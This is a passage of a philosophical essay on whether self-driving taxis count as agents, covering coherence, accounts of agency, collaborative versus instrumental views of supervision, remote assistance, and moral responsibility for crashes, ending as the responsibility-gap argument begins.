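A thermostat has one goal, while a self-driving taxi must make progress, keep its passengers comfortable and avoid collisions. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that an agent with several goals needs mechanisms that stop it from undoing with one action what it was trying to achieve with another, and that accounts of artificial agency tend to overlook this need.

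The intentional stance already requires coherence, because an observer can't read a stable set of goals into behaviour that keeps defeating itself. A realist, who thinks representations are actual states inside the system, has to add coherence as a separate requirement. A machine could contain many accurate representations and calculate well from each, and still work against itself. In a summary of the paper, Shea gives the example of wanting both to eat and to keep his friends' good opinion at a buffet. If he weighed these differently from one minute to the next, he might achieve neither. He thinks the risk of incoherence grows as a system's ways of choosing become more complex, and he notes that a good deal of incoherence is normal in people.

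A cost function with fixed weights is the kind of mechanism Shea has in mind, since it trades delay against collisions at the same rate every time the taxi plans. But fixed weights aren't enough to keep the taxi's behavior steady. The taxi in the earlier example slowed once p, its estimate of the probability of a person in the lane, rose above about 0.03. If p alternated between 0.02 and 0.04 from one scan to the next, the taxi would brake and accelerate several times a second. Each plan would be the best available at that moment, but together they would make the passengers sick without making anyone safer.

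One remedy is to penalize changes of plan. With a penalty equal to one second of delay, the taxi keeps its speed until p rises above about 0.044, and after slowing it doesn't speed up again until p falls below about 0.022. The flickering estimate now causes at most one change. Many household thermostats do something similar, turning the heating on slightly below the set temperature and off slightly above it so that it doesn't keep switching. Coherence therefore doesn't sharply separate thermostats from agents either. Shea presents it as a matter of degree, and a taxi's mechanisms are more sophisticated because they also have to balance different goals.

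The Waymo cars that stopped for school buses and then drove past them may have ranked the two rules the same way throughout, while their prediction about blocking the bus changed. Their behaviour looks like a clear failure of coherence, but a system with stable priorities can still defeat its own goals when its representations are wrong.

An end-to-end network has no visible weights to hold steady, so it would have to learn coherence in training. Rewards over a whole trip should discourage dithering, which wastes time and makes the ride less comfortable. Imitation gives less assurance, because a network that copied both cautious and impatient drivers could drive cautiously at one junction and impatiently at the next.

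### One car on five scales

These tests mostly give a yes-or-no answer. Dung instead proposes giving each system a profile on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. He doesn't assume that two systems can always be ranked by overall agency. Goal-directedness is the most basic dimension, since a system without any isn't an agent, however independently it moves.

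A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many situations and maintains them when disturbed. A self-driving taxi easily meets this standard. A stricter standard requires the system to represent the value of outcomes separately from which actions lead to them, and then to choose the action with the best expected result. A modular taxi that compares penalties before slowing meets this standard too. An end-to-end network might only have learned which output suits which scene, which is closer to what psychologists call habit. Experimenters distinguish habit from goal-directed action in animals by making a reward less attractive and seeing whether the animal stops working for it. A comparable test for a taxi would be to change the weight on delay and see whether its driving changes without more training.

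The taxi's autonomy is modest. It waits for a booking, much as a chatbot waits for a prompt, but then drives for half an hour without further prompting. Dung gives a high score only to systems that rely largely on learning about the world and can develop goals their designer didn't give them, as a cat can. A taxi with fixed settings doesn't develop new goals on the road.

A self-driving car does best on efficacy, the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. It moves a two-tonne vehicle through traffic, whereas an unaided language model only produces text. Driver assistance scores low because a human has to supervise it. A driverless taxi that occasionally asks remote staff a question falls just short of the top score, which Dung reserves for systems that succeed with no human assistance or monitoring.

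Dung follows Butlin in counting only a learned sensitivity to what leads to what, so a taxi's planning score depends on its history. A taxi that searches a city map with hand-written software might therefore score nothing for planning, even though it works out a route dozens of junctions long. It may qualify if its travel times come from data the fleet has gathered, because its knowledge of what leads where is then partly learned. Dung requires learning because planning should be flexible, but a route search that copes with any closed street already seems flexible enough.

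Intentionality means acting for reasons, and Dung gives two conditions that together are enough for it. The first is that the system has beliefs that are separate from its motivations, open to new evidence and able to combine with different goals. The taxi's estimate of a person in the lane partly meets this condition, since it changes with each scan and an engineer can pair it with any weight on collisions. The second is that the system can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them. Nothing in a planner that minimises penalties does this. Dung leaves open whether there are other ways to act for reasons, so failing the second condition doesn't prove that the taxi can't do so.

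## Arguments that a car only seems to act

Dung's profile is based on the assumption that any system that aims at something is an agent to some degree. Some philosophers would not accept that any car is an agent, however well it drove. On their view, a taxi that slows for the man at the kerb only seems to act. They give four main reasons: the car's goals belong to other people, it has no real beliefs or intentions, it has no self to act for, and it isn't conscious.

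### Borrowed goals

A passenger chooses where the taxi goes, and engineers choose how cautiously it drives. So one might argue:

1. An agent pursues goals of its own.
2. A self-driving car's goals belong to the people who design and use it.
3. So a self-driving car is not an agent.

Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) defends the second premise. Her main example is software that monitors a patient's mental health and, when the signs are unclear, overestimates the risk of self-harm. To explain why it errs in that direction, Popa points to its designers' wish to encourage people to seek help rather than to the workings of the software. She allows that such systems can set themselves sub-goals, as a taxi does when it decides to change lanes, but these serve goals that came with the design. In her view, even artificial organisms that reproduced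 would be serving the purposes of a research team, which might have chosen breeding because it was cheaper than building each generation. An animal's goals of survival and reproduction, by contrast, come from its biology.

Popa thinks that only advanced agents, such as human adults, act in pursuit of their own goals. But she credits AI systems with a minimal kind of agency, so she doesn't conclude that the car only seems to act. Anyone who uses her point to argue for that conclusion must defend the first premise separately.

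People who work for others pose a problem for that premise. A courier drives to addresses that a dispatcher gives her. A soldier ordered to hold a bridge may have had no say in the order and may see no point in it. We still say that the courier is driving and that the soldier is defending the bridge.

The objector can answer that these people have made the goal their own. The courier wants her wages, the soldier wants to stand by his friends, and either could refuse. A self-driving taxi has no further goal that reaching the address would serve, and it can't turn down a trip because it finds the trip pointless. A sheepdog is therefore a closer comparison. It herds sheep even though breeders selected its ancestors for herding, a shepherd trained it, and it has presumably never considered whether herding is worthwhile.

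A system can have a goal "of its own" either because the goal controls what the system does or because the system has adopted the goal and could give it up. The taxi's destination is its own in the first sense. If the passenger decides halfway that she would rather go home but forgets to tell the taxi, it still heads for the hotel. The network in the Tartu study that drove round the stop line was also pursuing something nobody wanted.

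Chai and Railton take a similar view in their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026). They class autonomous vehicles as agents but note that, for now, humans mostly specify the end goals of such systems. The car lacks the second kind of ownership, so it is much less independent than the courier. This affects whether the car acts alone and who is responsible for it, but it doesn't show that the car only seems to act.

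### Beliefs and intentions

The next argument applies the standard theory of action to everything that might act:

1. Something acts only if its beliefs, desires or intentions cause what it does.
2. A self-driving car has no beliefs, desires or intentions.
3. So a self-driving car never acts.

Functionalists, who identify a belief or desire by what it does, reject the second premise. The taxi's estimate that someone is in the lane changes with the evidence and combines with the weights in the cost function to slow the taxi down. Its route even functions partly as an intention, because the taxi plans its lanes and speeds around it and reconsiders it only if something changes, such as a street closing.

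This reply is not decisive, because a functionalist can also deny that the taxi believes anything. A human driver who believes that there is a child behind a parked van can mention it to her passenger, infer that school has finished, and remember it the next day. The taxi's estimate affects the planner and little else. Philosophers do not agree on how much of a belief's usual role a state must play to count as one. But Nyholm's argument requires only representations and goals, which the estimate and the cost function can provide whether or not they count as a belief and a desire.

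The philosopher Tyler Burge asks whether talk of representation explains anything. According to a review of his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he thinks one can always call a simple sensory state accurate or inaccurate, as people do with thermostats and plants. If stimulation at the system's surface already explains the state, calling it accurate or inaccurate adds nothing. The Uber car in Tempe seems different, because its predictions about the woman depended on its earlier classifications as well as on the laser pulses reaching its sensors. Describing its state as an error helped to explain the crash, though none of this proves that the car perceived her in Burge's sense.

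Popa discusses a related objection from followers of Wittgenstein, who say that a machine's behaviour may look purposeful even though it can be described in purely causal terms. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made a similar point about butterflies that mimic other species. People say that such a butterfly has its colours in order to avoid predators, but the colours have an ordinary causal history. Popa replies that the idea of minimal agency helps to distinguish AI systems from simple tools such as hammers. That shows that the idea is convenient, but not that it is true of cars. A better reply is that the butterfly's wings look the same whether or not a bird is near, whereas the taxi slows because the man is there. A human driver's nerves and muscles can also be described in causal terms, so such a description can't be enough to show that the taxi isn't an agent.

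Other philosophers reject the first premise. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, whose 2004 account Popa describes, define an agent in terms general enough to cover both people and machines. Their agent interacts with its surroundings, operates without outside influence, and adapts by learning from past interactions. Deborah Johnson objected that this ignores that humans designed the machine for a purpose. The account also fits a self-driving taxi imperfectly, since one with fixed settings does not learn on the road.

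There are independent reasons to doubt the first premise. According to the publisher's summary of Elisabeth Pacherie's *Agency*, a short book announced for May 2026, philosophers who start from human intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds of action. The premise implies that dogs never act if beliefs require language, as Davidson thought. But if beliefs require much less, it is harder to deny that the taxi has them. The objector needs to name something that dogs have and taxis lack, and the two obvious candidates are life and consciousness.

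### A self to act for

A dog that fails to find food will eventually die, but a taxi that fails to find an address is none the worse for it. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), built an account of agency around differences of this kind. It supports the following argument:

1. An agent marks itself off from its surroundings, is an active source of its interactions with them, and regulates those interactions by norms that arise from its own organisation.
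2. A self-driving car doesn't mark itself off in this way, and its norms come from other people.
3. So a self-driving car is not an agent.

The first condition excludes things that count as units only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace, but nothing about the objects themselves makes them a unit. A bacterium's chemical reactions, by contrast, produce the parts and the membrane that keep those reactions going. Any of these reactions would tend to run down if removed from the network.

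The second condition is harder to state. It can't require the agent to supply the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor do statistics settle it. Someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in nearly the same way after the first split second. Barandiaran and colleagues say instead that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other:

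dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of its surroundings. In the first two equations, each affects how the other changes, under a set of conditions Q. In the third, the agent itself changes some of those conditions, p, during some period T. The diver's muscles took her from standing on rock to falling freely, after which gravity moved her. A taxi does something similar when it releases its brakes at the top of a hill.

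The third condition concerns norms. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person, but they aren't actions, because no norm of her own governs them. A cold kitten has a norm, since it must stay warm to live, but when its mother warms it, the mother is acting. The bacterium in the table is swimming towards food, and Barandiaran and colleagues count it as an agent. The table's entries for the taxi show what their conditions seem to imply.

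| Condition | Bacterium | Self-driving taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Marks itself off from its surroundings | yes, it makes and repairs its own membrane | no, a factory built it and mechanics repair it |
| Actively changes how it interacts with them | yes, it changes how its flagella rotate | partly, since it steers and brakes |
| Follows norms that arise from its own organisation | yes, it must feed to go on existing | no, engineers set its goals and penalties |

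A taxi that drives itself to a charger when its battery runs low looks more like it is feeding, because charging keeps it running. But a taxi with a flat battery stays intact and will work again when somebody charges it next week, whereas a bacterium that runs out of energy falls apart. The engineers also decided how low the battery should get before the taxi heads for the charger.

Popa cites Barandiaran and colleagues to support her view that AI systems have minimal agency under norms that people set. She relies on their loose opening description, in which a system does something by itself "according to a certain goal or norm". Their final definition is stricter. They conclude that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, for example by optimising an externally fixed function. A planner that minimises a cost function written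 by engineers fits that example almost exactly, and so does a network trained on rewards that engineers chose.

Metabolism is the clearest illustration of the definition, but the definition does not require it. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is sufficient for agency but may not be necessary. Other self-sustaining patterns could also count, such as habits or patterns of brain activity that persist because the system keeps acting on them, so a future machine might qualify. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still understands agency as organised autonomy and applies the idea to purposeful systems from protocells to humans.

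The best reply accepts what this account says about the car but questions whether all agency has to be like that. Salmon swim upstream to spawn, and many die soon afterwards. Their swimming is surely something they do, but it is hard to explain by how it helps keep them alive. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that the swimming sustains some of the processes that make up the fish while it lasts, or that norms need not be tied directly to survival. They also say they don't expect their definition to fit every legitimate use of the word "agent". If it doesn't, the taxi can fail their conditions and still be an agent in List and Pettit's sense. Even so, the taxi does differ from living things, because nothing in its own organisation makes arriving better for it than getting lost.

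### Burge's primitive agency

Burge also starts from living things, but he identifies action by how an organism controls its behaviour. *Agency in the Natural World* (Pollon, 2019) sets out his account. Burge thinks that philosophers have made action too intellectual by requiring beliefs and intentions. He defines primitive action as functioning, coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its "central behavioral capacities" and not purely from its subsystems. Examples are swimming, eating and navigating, which probably occur even in single-celled creatures such as paramecia. A paramecium acts as a whole when it turns so that the opening of its gullet faces food, but not when proteins pass through its membrane. Shivering and sneezing involve the whole organism and have functions, but Burge treats them as passive because central capacities don't normally coordinate them.

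Much the same distinction applies to a taxi. Slowing for the man involves the whole vehicle, coordinated by the planner, whereas a fan switching on to cool the computer is more like sweating. But the taxi doesn't meet Burge's account as it stands, because he describes organisms and explains biological function by what helps them survive to mate. The taxi would come much closer if functions could also come from design.

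Pollon objects to Burge's account that nobody can tell which of a paramecium's capacities are central. The nucleus helps to regulate almost every process in the cell, so if it is the control centre, every behaviour would count as an action. If only direct control counts, swimming may not be an action, because in many single-celled algae the sensors and ion gates at the cell's surface do most of the steering. Pollon concludes that the account is trivial, because no biological finding could refute it. The objection is weaker for a modular taxi, because engineers can say which component coordinates the driving. Burge's account of primitive biological agency is therefore easier to apply to the taxi than to a paramecium.

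Pollon proposes that basic agents move towards the place that is best for them overall, given needs that often compete. *Daphnia*, a tiny freshwater crustacean, does this when it moves up and down in the water each day, guided by several senses. A self-driving taxi also balances competing demands as it moves, but these come from passengers and engineers, which again raises the question of whose needs they are.

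Burge disagrees with Barandiaran and colleagues about the planner. For Burge, behaviour becomes action when something central coordinates it. Barandiaran and colleagues worry that a subsystem that controls the rest by a fixed norm acts as an external constraint, so that the system as a whole isn't really controlling itself. They admit that they haven't settled how this applies to reflexes. A taxi run by an end-to-end network, which has no separate planner, might do better by their standard on this point and worse by Burge's, although it could drive exactly like a taxi that has one.

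### Consciousness

The last argument is the simplest to state:

1. Only a conscious being can act.
2. A self-driving car is not conscious.
3. So a self-driving car doesn't act.

Chai and Railton distinguish phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences such as pains and the look of colours, from access consciousness, which they define as the ability to represent one's own mental states and use this to guide thought and action. They see little reason to believe that present AI agents have experiences, but stress that no one understands well what experience is or what it contributes to thought. They think that a system that builds a model of itself may have the beginnings of access consciousness. When the Waymo taxi in Austin sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus had active signals, its software had presumably detected that its own classification was doubtful. That is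 a very small step towards access consciousness, and it doesn't suggest that the taxi experienced anything while waiting behind the bus.

Some philosophers, including Kenneth Himma in a 2009 article, tie agency to consciousness. One motive is the idea that an action needs someone who does it. When a person raises her arm, she is usually aware of raising it, whereas if someone else lifts it, she only notices it moving. If nothing inside the taxi has a point of view, it can seem that no one does the slowing. A second motive is the previous argument about beliefs. If only conscious beings really believe and want things, and action requires beliefs and wants, then only conscious beings act.

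Experienced drivers often brake or change gear while thinking about something else and remember nothing of it later. This shows that a particular action doesn't need conscious attention, but not that an agent can lack consciousness, because the drivers are still conscious people. Companies are a better counterexample to the claim that agents must be conscious, since Chai and Railton, like List and Pettit, count them as agents although they have no unified mind. The objector can answer that a company acts only through conscious people. But that answer no longer requires the agent itself to be conscious, and conscious people also designed the taxi and told it where to go.

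The explanations that led Nyholm to call the car an agent also don't depend on consciousness. Suppose two taxis ran the same software, and one somehow had experiences that made no difference to its driving. Both would slow for the man, both could be wrong about where he was going, and engineers would repair them in the same way. The experiences might matter a great deal morally, but they would not be needed to explain why the taxi slowed.

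It is more plausible that *moral* agency requires consciousness. Blame seems to presuppose someone who can understand what she did to another person, and perhaps feel remorse. Understanding a victim's pain may in turn require having felt pain. If so, the taxi lacks responsible agency for one more reason. It could still have basic agency, and also principled agency if it drives within traffic rules, because neither requires understanding why hitting someone is wrong. Anyone who thinks moral agency is possible without consciousness would need a separate argument for that.

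### Facts about cars and uses of a word

Popa and Nyholm both accept that people give the car its goals and that the car then pursues them without anyone steering it. If we set aside the word "agent", they don't seem to disagree about cars on this point. A critic who went further and said that something can't be an agent if people gave it its goals would be proposing a stricter use of the word.

The same is largely true of Barandiaran and colleagues and of List and Pettit. Neither account depends on a taxi metabolising or a bacterium planning a route. The two accounts group things for different purposes, and both groupings can be useful as long as nobody applies conclusions about one sense of "agent" to the other.

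Chai and Railton try to avoid a single definition of an agent. They instead assess how far something has seven capacities: representing things, having goals, assigning expected values to possible behaviours, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. They see little reason to deny some agency to a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle, or to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Someone who refused to call a self-driving taxi an agent could still rate its capacities the same way as someone who accepted the term, scoring it high on representation and planning, and low on learning if its settings stay fixed on the road.

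Other disagreements are about the car itself and would remain even if nobody used the word "agent". Engineers can test whether a particular network has a state that registers people, sometimes wrongly. They can also find out whether that state affects anything besides braking, but they won't learn from this how much it must affect to count as a belief. Another such disagreement is whether a car has experiences, and there is no accepted test for that.

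Pauer-Studer's claim that robots have beliefs and desires only metaphorically is partly about words and partly about facts. It is true if it means that the taxi's states do far less than a human's beliefs, but this does not refute Nyholm's argument. The claim could also mean that the taxi has no internal state that carries information about the man, guides its speed and can be wrong. An engineer with access to a modular taxi can show that this is false.

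## Whether the car acts alone or under human direction

Even if a taxi has goals and representations and acts on them, it may not act alone. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh wrote that when someone uses an automated car, we can assume "all agency is entirely transferred to the machine". Nyholm rejects this view. He prefers that of a 2012 US Defense Science Board report, which says that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier or sailor is. He thinks a self-driving car has fairly sophisticated agency but exercises it only together with people who direct it.

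### Rules, referees and reasons

In principled agency, rules limit how an agent may pursue its goal. For example, outfield footballers try to score but may not use their hands. Nyholm attributes this kind of agency to the car because its makers program it to follow traffic rules strictly. "Strictly" is an overstatement for a car whose planner weighs rules against delay, but people who generally respect the law also make exceptions.

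An agent has supervised and deferential agency if it also acts under an authority who watches it and can stop it or take over, as a referee can stop play. Nyholm thinks the car has this kind of agency too. Its supervisor may be a person in the car who can take the wheel, or engineers who monitor the cars and update them. In either case, he writes, the car must always defer to somebody.

He denies that the car has responsible agency, because it can't exchange reasons with someone who criticises its driving. A responsible agent can understand criticism, and then either change what she does or defend it by appealing to principles that her critic could also accept. If two people disagree about whether one of them drove too fast, they owe each other reasons. Neither can settle the matter by giving an order, as a referee can in football even when the referee is wrong.

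Pettit's distinction between personal and non-personal agents helps to explain why. A personal agent can tell others what it believes and intends, and commit itself, so that they can hold it to its word. Pettit's tidying robot can't do this, and neither can a taxi. Suppose a voice in the taxi announces that the taxi will let the man at the kerb cross, but the taxi drives on. The announcement was false, but the taxi hasn't broken a promise, because the announcement has no effect on its planner. Engineers could make the announcements more reliable by connecting the voice to the planner, but the taxi still wouldn't understand that it owed the man anything. A company, by contrast, can commit itself through people with the authority to speak for it, as Google did when it promised better software after the collision with the bus in 2016.

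### Raking leaves and robbing a bank

A small child may play with her toys while her parents watch. She plays because she wants to, so Nyholm calls this individual agency. If a parent tells her to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it well, Nyholm says they are collaborating, even if the child does most of the work. The parents supervise her in both cases, but only the raking serves a goal that a parent set.

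Nyholm thinks a car is always in the position of the child with the rake, because other people set its goals. He concludes that the car's agency is collaborative. Unlike the car, a child can also act independently.

Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank on the adult's initiative to work out who is responsible for what such partners do. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible. Nyholm applies the same reasoning to cars. In a case modelled on the Tesla accident, a human in the car supervises the driving and would take over if needed, and is therefore responsible. In a case modelled on the Google crash, the makers monitor the car and keep updating it so it drives as they think it should, so they are the main people responsible.

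Responsibility is harder to assign when someone buys a car that its maker keeps monitoring and updating. The owner then sets the car's goal, while the maker determines how the car pursues it. Nyholm doesn't try to settle such cases but suggests five questions to ask about them. The table gives the answers that seem right for a car with driver assistance and for a hired driverless taxi.

| Nyholm's question | Driver assistance | Hired driverless taxi |
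|---|---|---|
| Who supervises and controls the car? | the driver | the taxi company |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | the driver | the passenger starts the trip, and the company can halt the fleet |
| Whose preferences about driving style does it follow? | mostly the maker's | the company's |
| Who is best placed to observe how it behaves on the road? | the driver | the company, from the car's sensors and records |
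| Who understands broadly how it works? | the maker | the company |

Nyholm adds that ownership and people's roles matter. With driver assistance, the answers are split between the driver and the maker. With the taxi, the answer is nearly always the company, so a hired taxi is an easier case than a privately owned car.

### Partner or instrument

In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) accepts that self-driving cars are supervised agents and that the humans are responsible in Nyholm's cases, but he denies that the humans and the cars are doing anything together. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side down a street, for example, aren't going for a walk together. Philosophers generally agree that this is because the strangers lack a shared intention, though they disagree about what a shared intention is.

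Some well-known accounts rule out cars immediately. Margaret Gilbert thinks that people who share an intention take on obligations to each other, which only an agent capable of responsibility can do. John Searle thinks that shared intentions consist of "we-intentions", a basic biological phenomenon. Köhler considers Michael Bratman's account Nyholm's best hope, because it requires less. Suppose two people are carrying a sofa upstairs. On Bratman's account, as Köhler presents it, they share an intention if:

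1. each intends that the two of them carry the sofa up;
2. each intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and by way of detailed plans that fit together;
3. all this is common knowledge between them.

Scott Shapiro extended the account to groups in which one member has authority over another. The subordinate intends to fit her plans to the orders, and the person in charge intends that she do so. But both must still intend that they carry out the activity together.

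A taxi and its passenger don't need to meet even the first condition. The passenger intends to use the taxi to get to her hotel, and the taxi has the hotel as its destination. Nothing in the taxi has to represent what it and the passenger are doing jointly, and such a representation wouldn't improve its driving. Köhler allows that someone might build a machine that met all the conditions, but he argues that supervision alone doesn't guarantee them.

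Nyholm could reasonably reply that Bratman's conditions are too strict. A three-year-old who helps her father rake leaves probably has no views about common knowledge or plans that fit together, yet most people would say that they are raking the leaves together. But Nyholm would then need a weaker account that counts the taxi as acting together with people without also counting every barn cat whose owner wants fewer mice.

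Köhler thinks such animals are the right comparison. People use horses for transport and dogs to find drugs, and we already have norms for using agents of this kind as instruments. Police dog trainers must prepare the dogs well enough for the job, make sure handlers can control them, and warn the handlers about the risks. The handlers must keep the dogs from hurting bystanders. A trainer or handler who neglects these duties is responsible if a dog bites someone as a result. Köhler holds the makers and users of AI systems to stricter versions of these norms, because they have more control over a machine than a trainer has over a dog.

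He doesn't think it matters that nobody can predict exactly what the machine will do. A chess program's moves are also unpredictable, but they can't hurt anyone. Sending out an armed robot without knowing what it will do is reckless, and whoever sends it is responsible for the result. In his view, exposing a bystander to a 5% risk of harm is morally the same whether someone does it with a dog or with a machine that isn't an agent.

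The two views usually give the same verdict. Köhler remarks that Nyholm's five questions are the ones we would ask about an instrument. The views differ slightly over a hired taxi, because the passenger chooses the destination but the company controls how the taxi drives, whereas in the bank robbery the adult did both. Choosing the destination doesn't seem enough to make a passenger responsible for a crash on the way to her hotel, and Köhler's view explains more directly why. She is like a tourist who hires a pony from a riding stable. The tourist has a few duties, such as not frightening the pony, but the stable chose it, trained it and knows its habits. When the taxi is empty, as it was when it passed the school bus in Austin in January 2026, there is no passenger who could be a partner.

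### What remote staff can do

Köhler's argument, like Nyholm's, starts from the premise that people supervise the car. In a driverless taxi nobody sits ready to take the wheel, so the obvious candidates are the remote staff. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about them. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, was among those that replied, and Markey's office published its letter together with those of the other companies. Four of the companies described their arrangements as follows:

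| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | answer the car's questions and suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines |
| Tesla | give advice, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Aurora | give information and advice | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh |
| May Mobility | suggest or approve driving choices | Ann Arbor, Michigan |

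According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person, or somewhat fewer if part of the fleet was parked. When a car sent a question, a staff member answered it, usually within seconds, and then took the next question from any car in the fleet, rather than watching particular cars. Waymo also had a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said it had never used it outside training.

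No company would say how often its cars request remote help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo replied that the raw number isn't material, because the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. The staffing figures set only a loose upper limit on the number of answers. With 70 people on duty at all times, staff work a total of 11,760 hours a week. If each answer took 30 seconds, they could give at most 1.4 million answers a week, or about 3.5 for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. The true number is probably much lower, but these figures can't show whether a typical car gets an answer once a trip or once a month.

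Waymo's remote staff supervise its cars much less closely than a parent watching a child rake leaves. Each looks after 43 cars and responds when one signals for help. Waymo says that remote staff play no part in avoiding collisions, which the car has to do by itself. In Santa Monica, one of its cars braked, hit a pupil and stopped. A remote assistant in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, the NTSB reported.

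The car doesn't always defer to people, either. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because the taxi in Austin accepted the wrong answer about the school bus. But the two cases may involve different kinds of advice. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist is about to enter it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. The Austin taxi had asked whether the bus's signals were active, and it could hardly check the answer against its own view of the bus if that view had left it unsure. The car is therefore least able to reject bad advice when it most needs help. Markey's office also asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence, which Waymo doesn't require of its staff in the Philippines, but the NTSB had located this assistant in Michigan.

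### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost electricity and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars stalled and blocked streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was making the safest choice. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

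This can happen quickly. Suppose 70 people are free to answer and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 140 requests a minute. If the cars send 100 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. If they send 200, the queue grows by 60 cars a minute. After ten minutes it holds 600 cars, and the last one will wait more than four minutes at a junction that its software could already handle. (The rates are invented, and Waymo hasn't said how many cars stalled or for how long.) Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile phone networks failed too, so some cars may have been unable to reach anyone.

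The stalled cars were under closer human direction than usual in one respect, because they were waiting for a person's approval. But no person had decided that this car should wait at this junction. The company had decided earlier how readily a car should ask for help and how many people should be there to answer. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution when its service was new and is now adapting them to its current scale. Koopman, who had analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings of George Mason University concluded that remote assistance needs regulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

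Both philosophers can accept Koopman's diagnosis. Nyholm would say that the senior partner in the collaboration was too busy to do its part, and Köhler that the company failed to keep reasonable control of its instruments. But their examples mostly concern one machine and the people around it, and some of the trouble in San Francisco arose between machines. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Freeing them might require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the remote staff handle each car in isolation.

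As the power cut went on, Waymo suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. This is supervision in Nyholm's full sense, because an authority saw what its agents were doing and stopped them. But Waymo was supervising the fleet as a whole, and it acted too late for the cars that had already stalled. Nyholm's premise is therefore true of the company and its fleet over hours or days, but usually nobody is watching a taxi in the seconds when it slows, or fails to slow, for a man at the kerb.

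### Can an update supervise what has already happened?

Three days after the power cut, Waymo announced software updates that would give its cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Nyholm's version of the Google case relies on updates like these, because he treats engineers who monitor a car and regularly change its software as its supervisors. But unlike intervening during a drive, changing the software afterwards can't affect that drive, so Waymo's updates gave it no control over what its cars had done on Saturday.

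They do show that Waymo could have made the cars behave differently. Whether it should have done so beforehand depends on what it knew or ought to have foreseen, and a company has more reason to foresee an incident when similar ones have already happened. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that, before the recall in December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 occasions since the start of the school year on which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. NHTSA had opened an evaluation on 17 October. A later update could not have changed how the first of these cars behaved, but once Waymo knew about the problem, it could have kept its cars away from school bus routes until it had a remedy that worked. Each time it let them keep driving there, it exercised the authority that Nyholm describes before the next car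 reached a bus.

An update made afterwards has more to do with responsible agency, which Nyholm defines partly as the ability to change one's conduct in response to criticism. When officials complained about how the cars behaved around school buses, the cars couldn't understand the complaint or decide to drive differently. Waymo could understand it and decide to change how the cars drove. It could also dispute criticism, as when it told Markey that the number of questions its cars ask is not material.

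## Whether anyone is morally responsible for what the car does

Waymo's school bus cases are easier to judge than most, because officials had complained and the company knew what its cars might do. Philosophers usually hold that we can blame someone for a harm only if she had enough control over what happened and either knew what might happen or was at fault for not knowing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control. If the brakes fail after she has ignored a warning light for a month, we can blame her, even if she thought the car was safe.

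### A crash with no negligent party

A hired driverless taxi is carrying a passenger through a city at 25 miles an hour. Ahead, a woman is on a crosswalk, carrying a tall mirror to her new flat. The mirror hides everything except her feet. Because she holds it at a slight angle, the taxi's cameras pick up the reflection of an empty pavement, and most of the laser pulses bounce off to one side. The network that detects people learned to do so from millions of recorded scenes, none of them like this one, and it registers her half a second late. Otherwise the taxi would have stopped a metre short of her. Instead it hits her at about 18 miles an hour and breaks her leg. (The figures assume that it brakes at 7 metres per second squared.)

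Suppose nobody was careless. The company had tested the taxi with people carrying boxes, ladders and umbrellas, outside reviewers had approved the tests, and the fleet injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Nobody had reported a similar incident. Still, many human drivers would have noticed the feet, so this isn't like a tree falling on someone in a storm. The woman may well feel that somebody should be held responsible.

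### Why there might be a gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the way we assign responsibility for ordinary machines. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the person who lit it is responsible, because everyone knows how candles burn. If it explodes, the manufacturer is. A device's instructions transfer control to the user by telling her what the device will do. Matthias thinks that machines that learn upset this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

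1. Someone is responsible for what a machine does only if she can control and predict it well enough.
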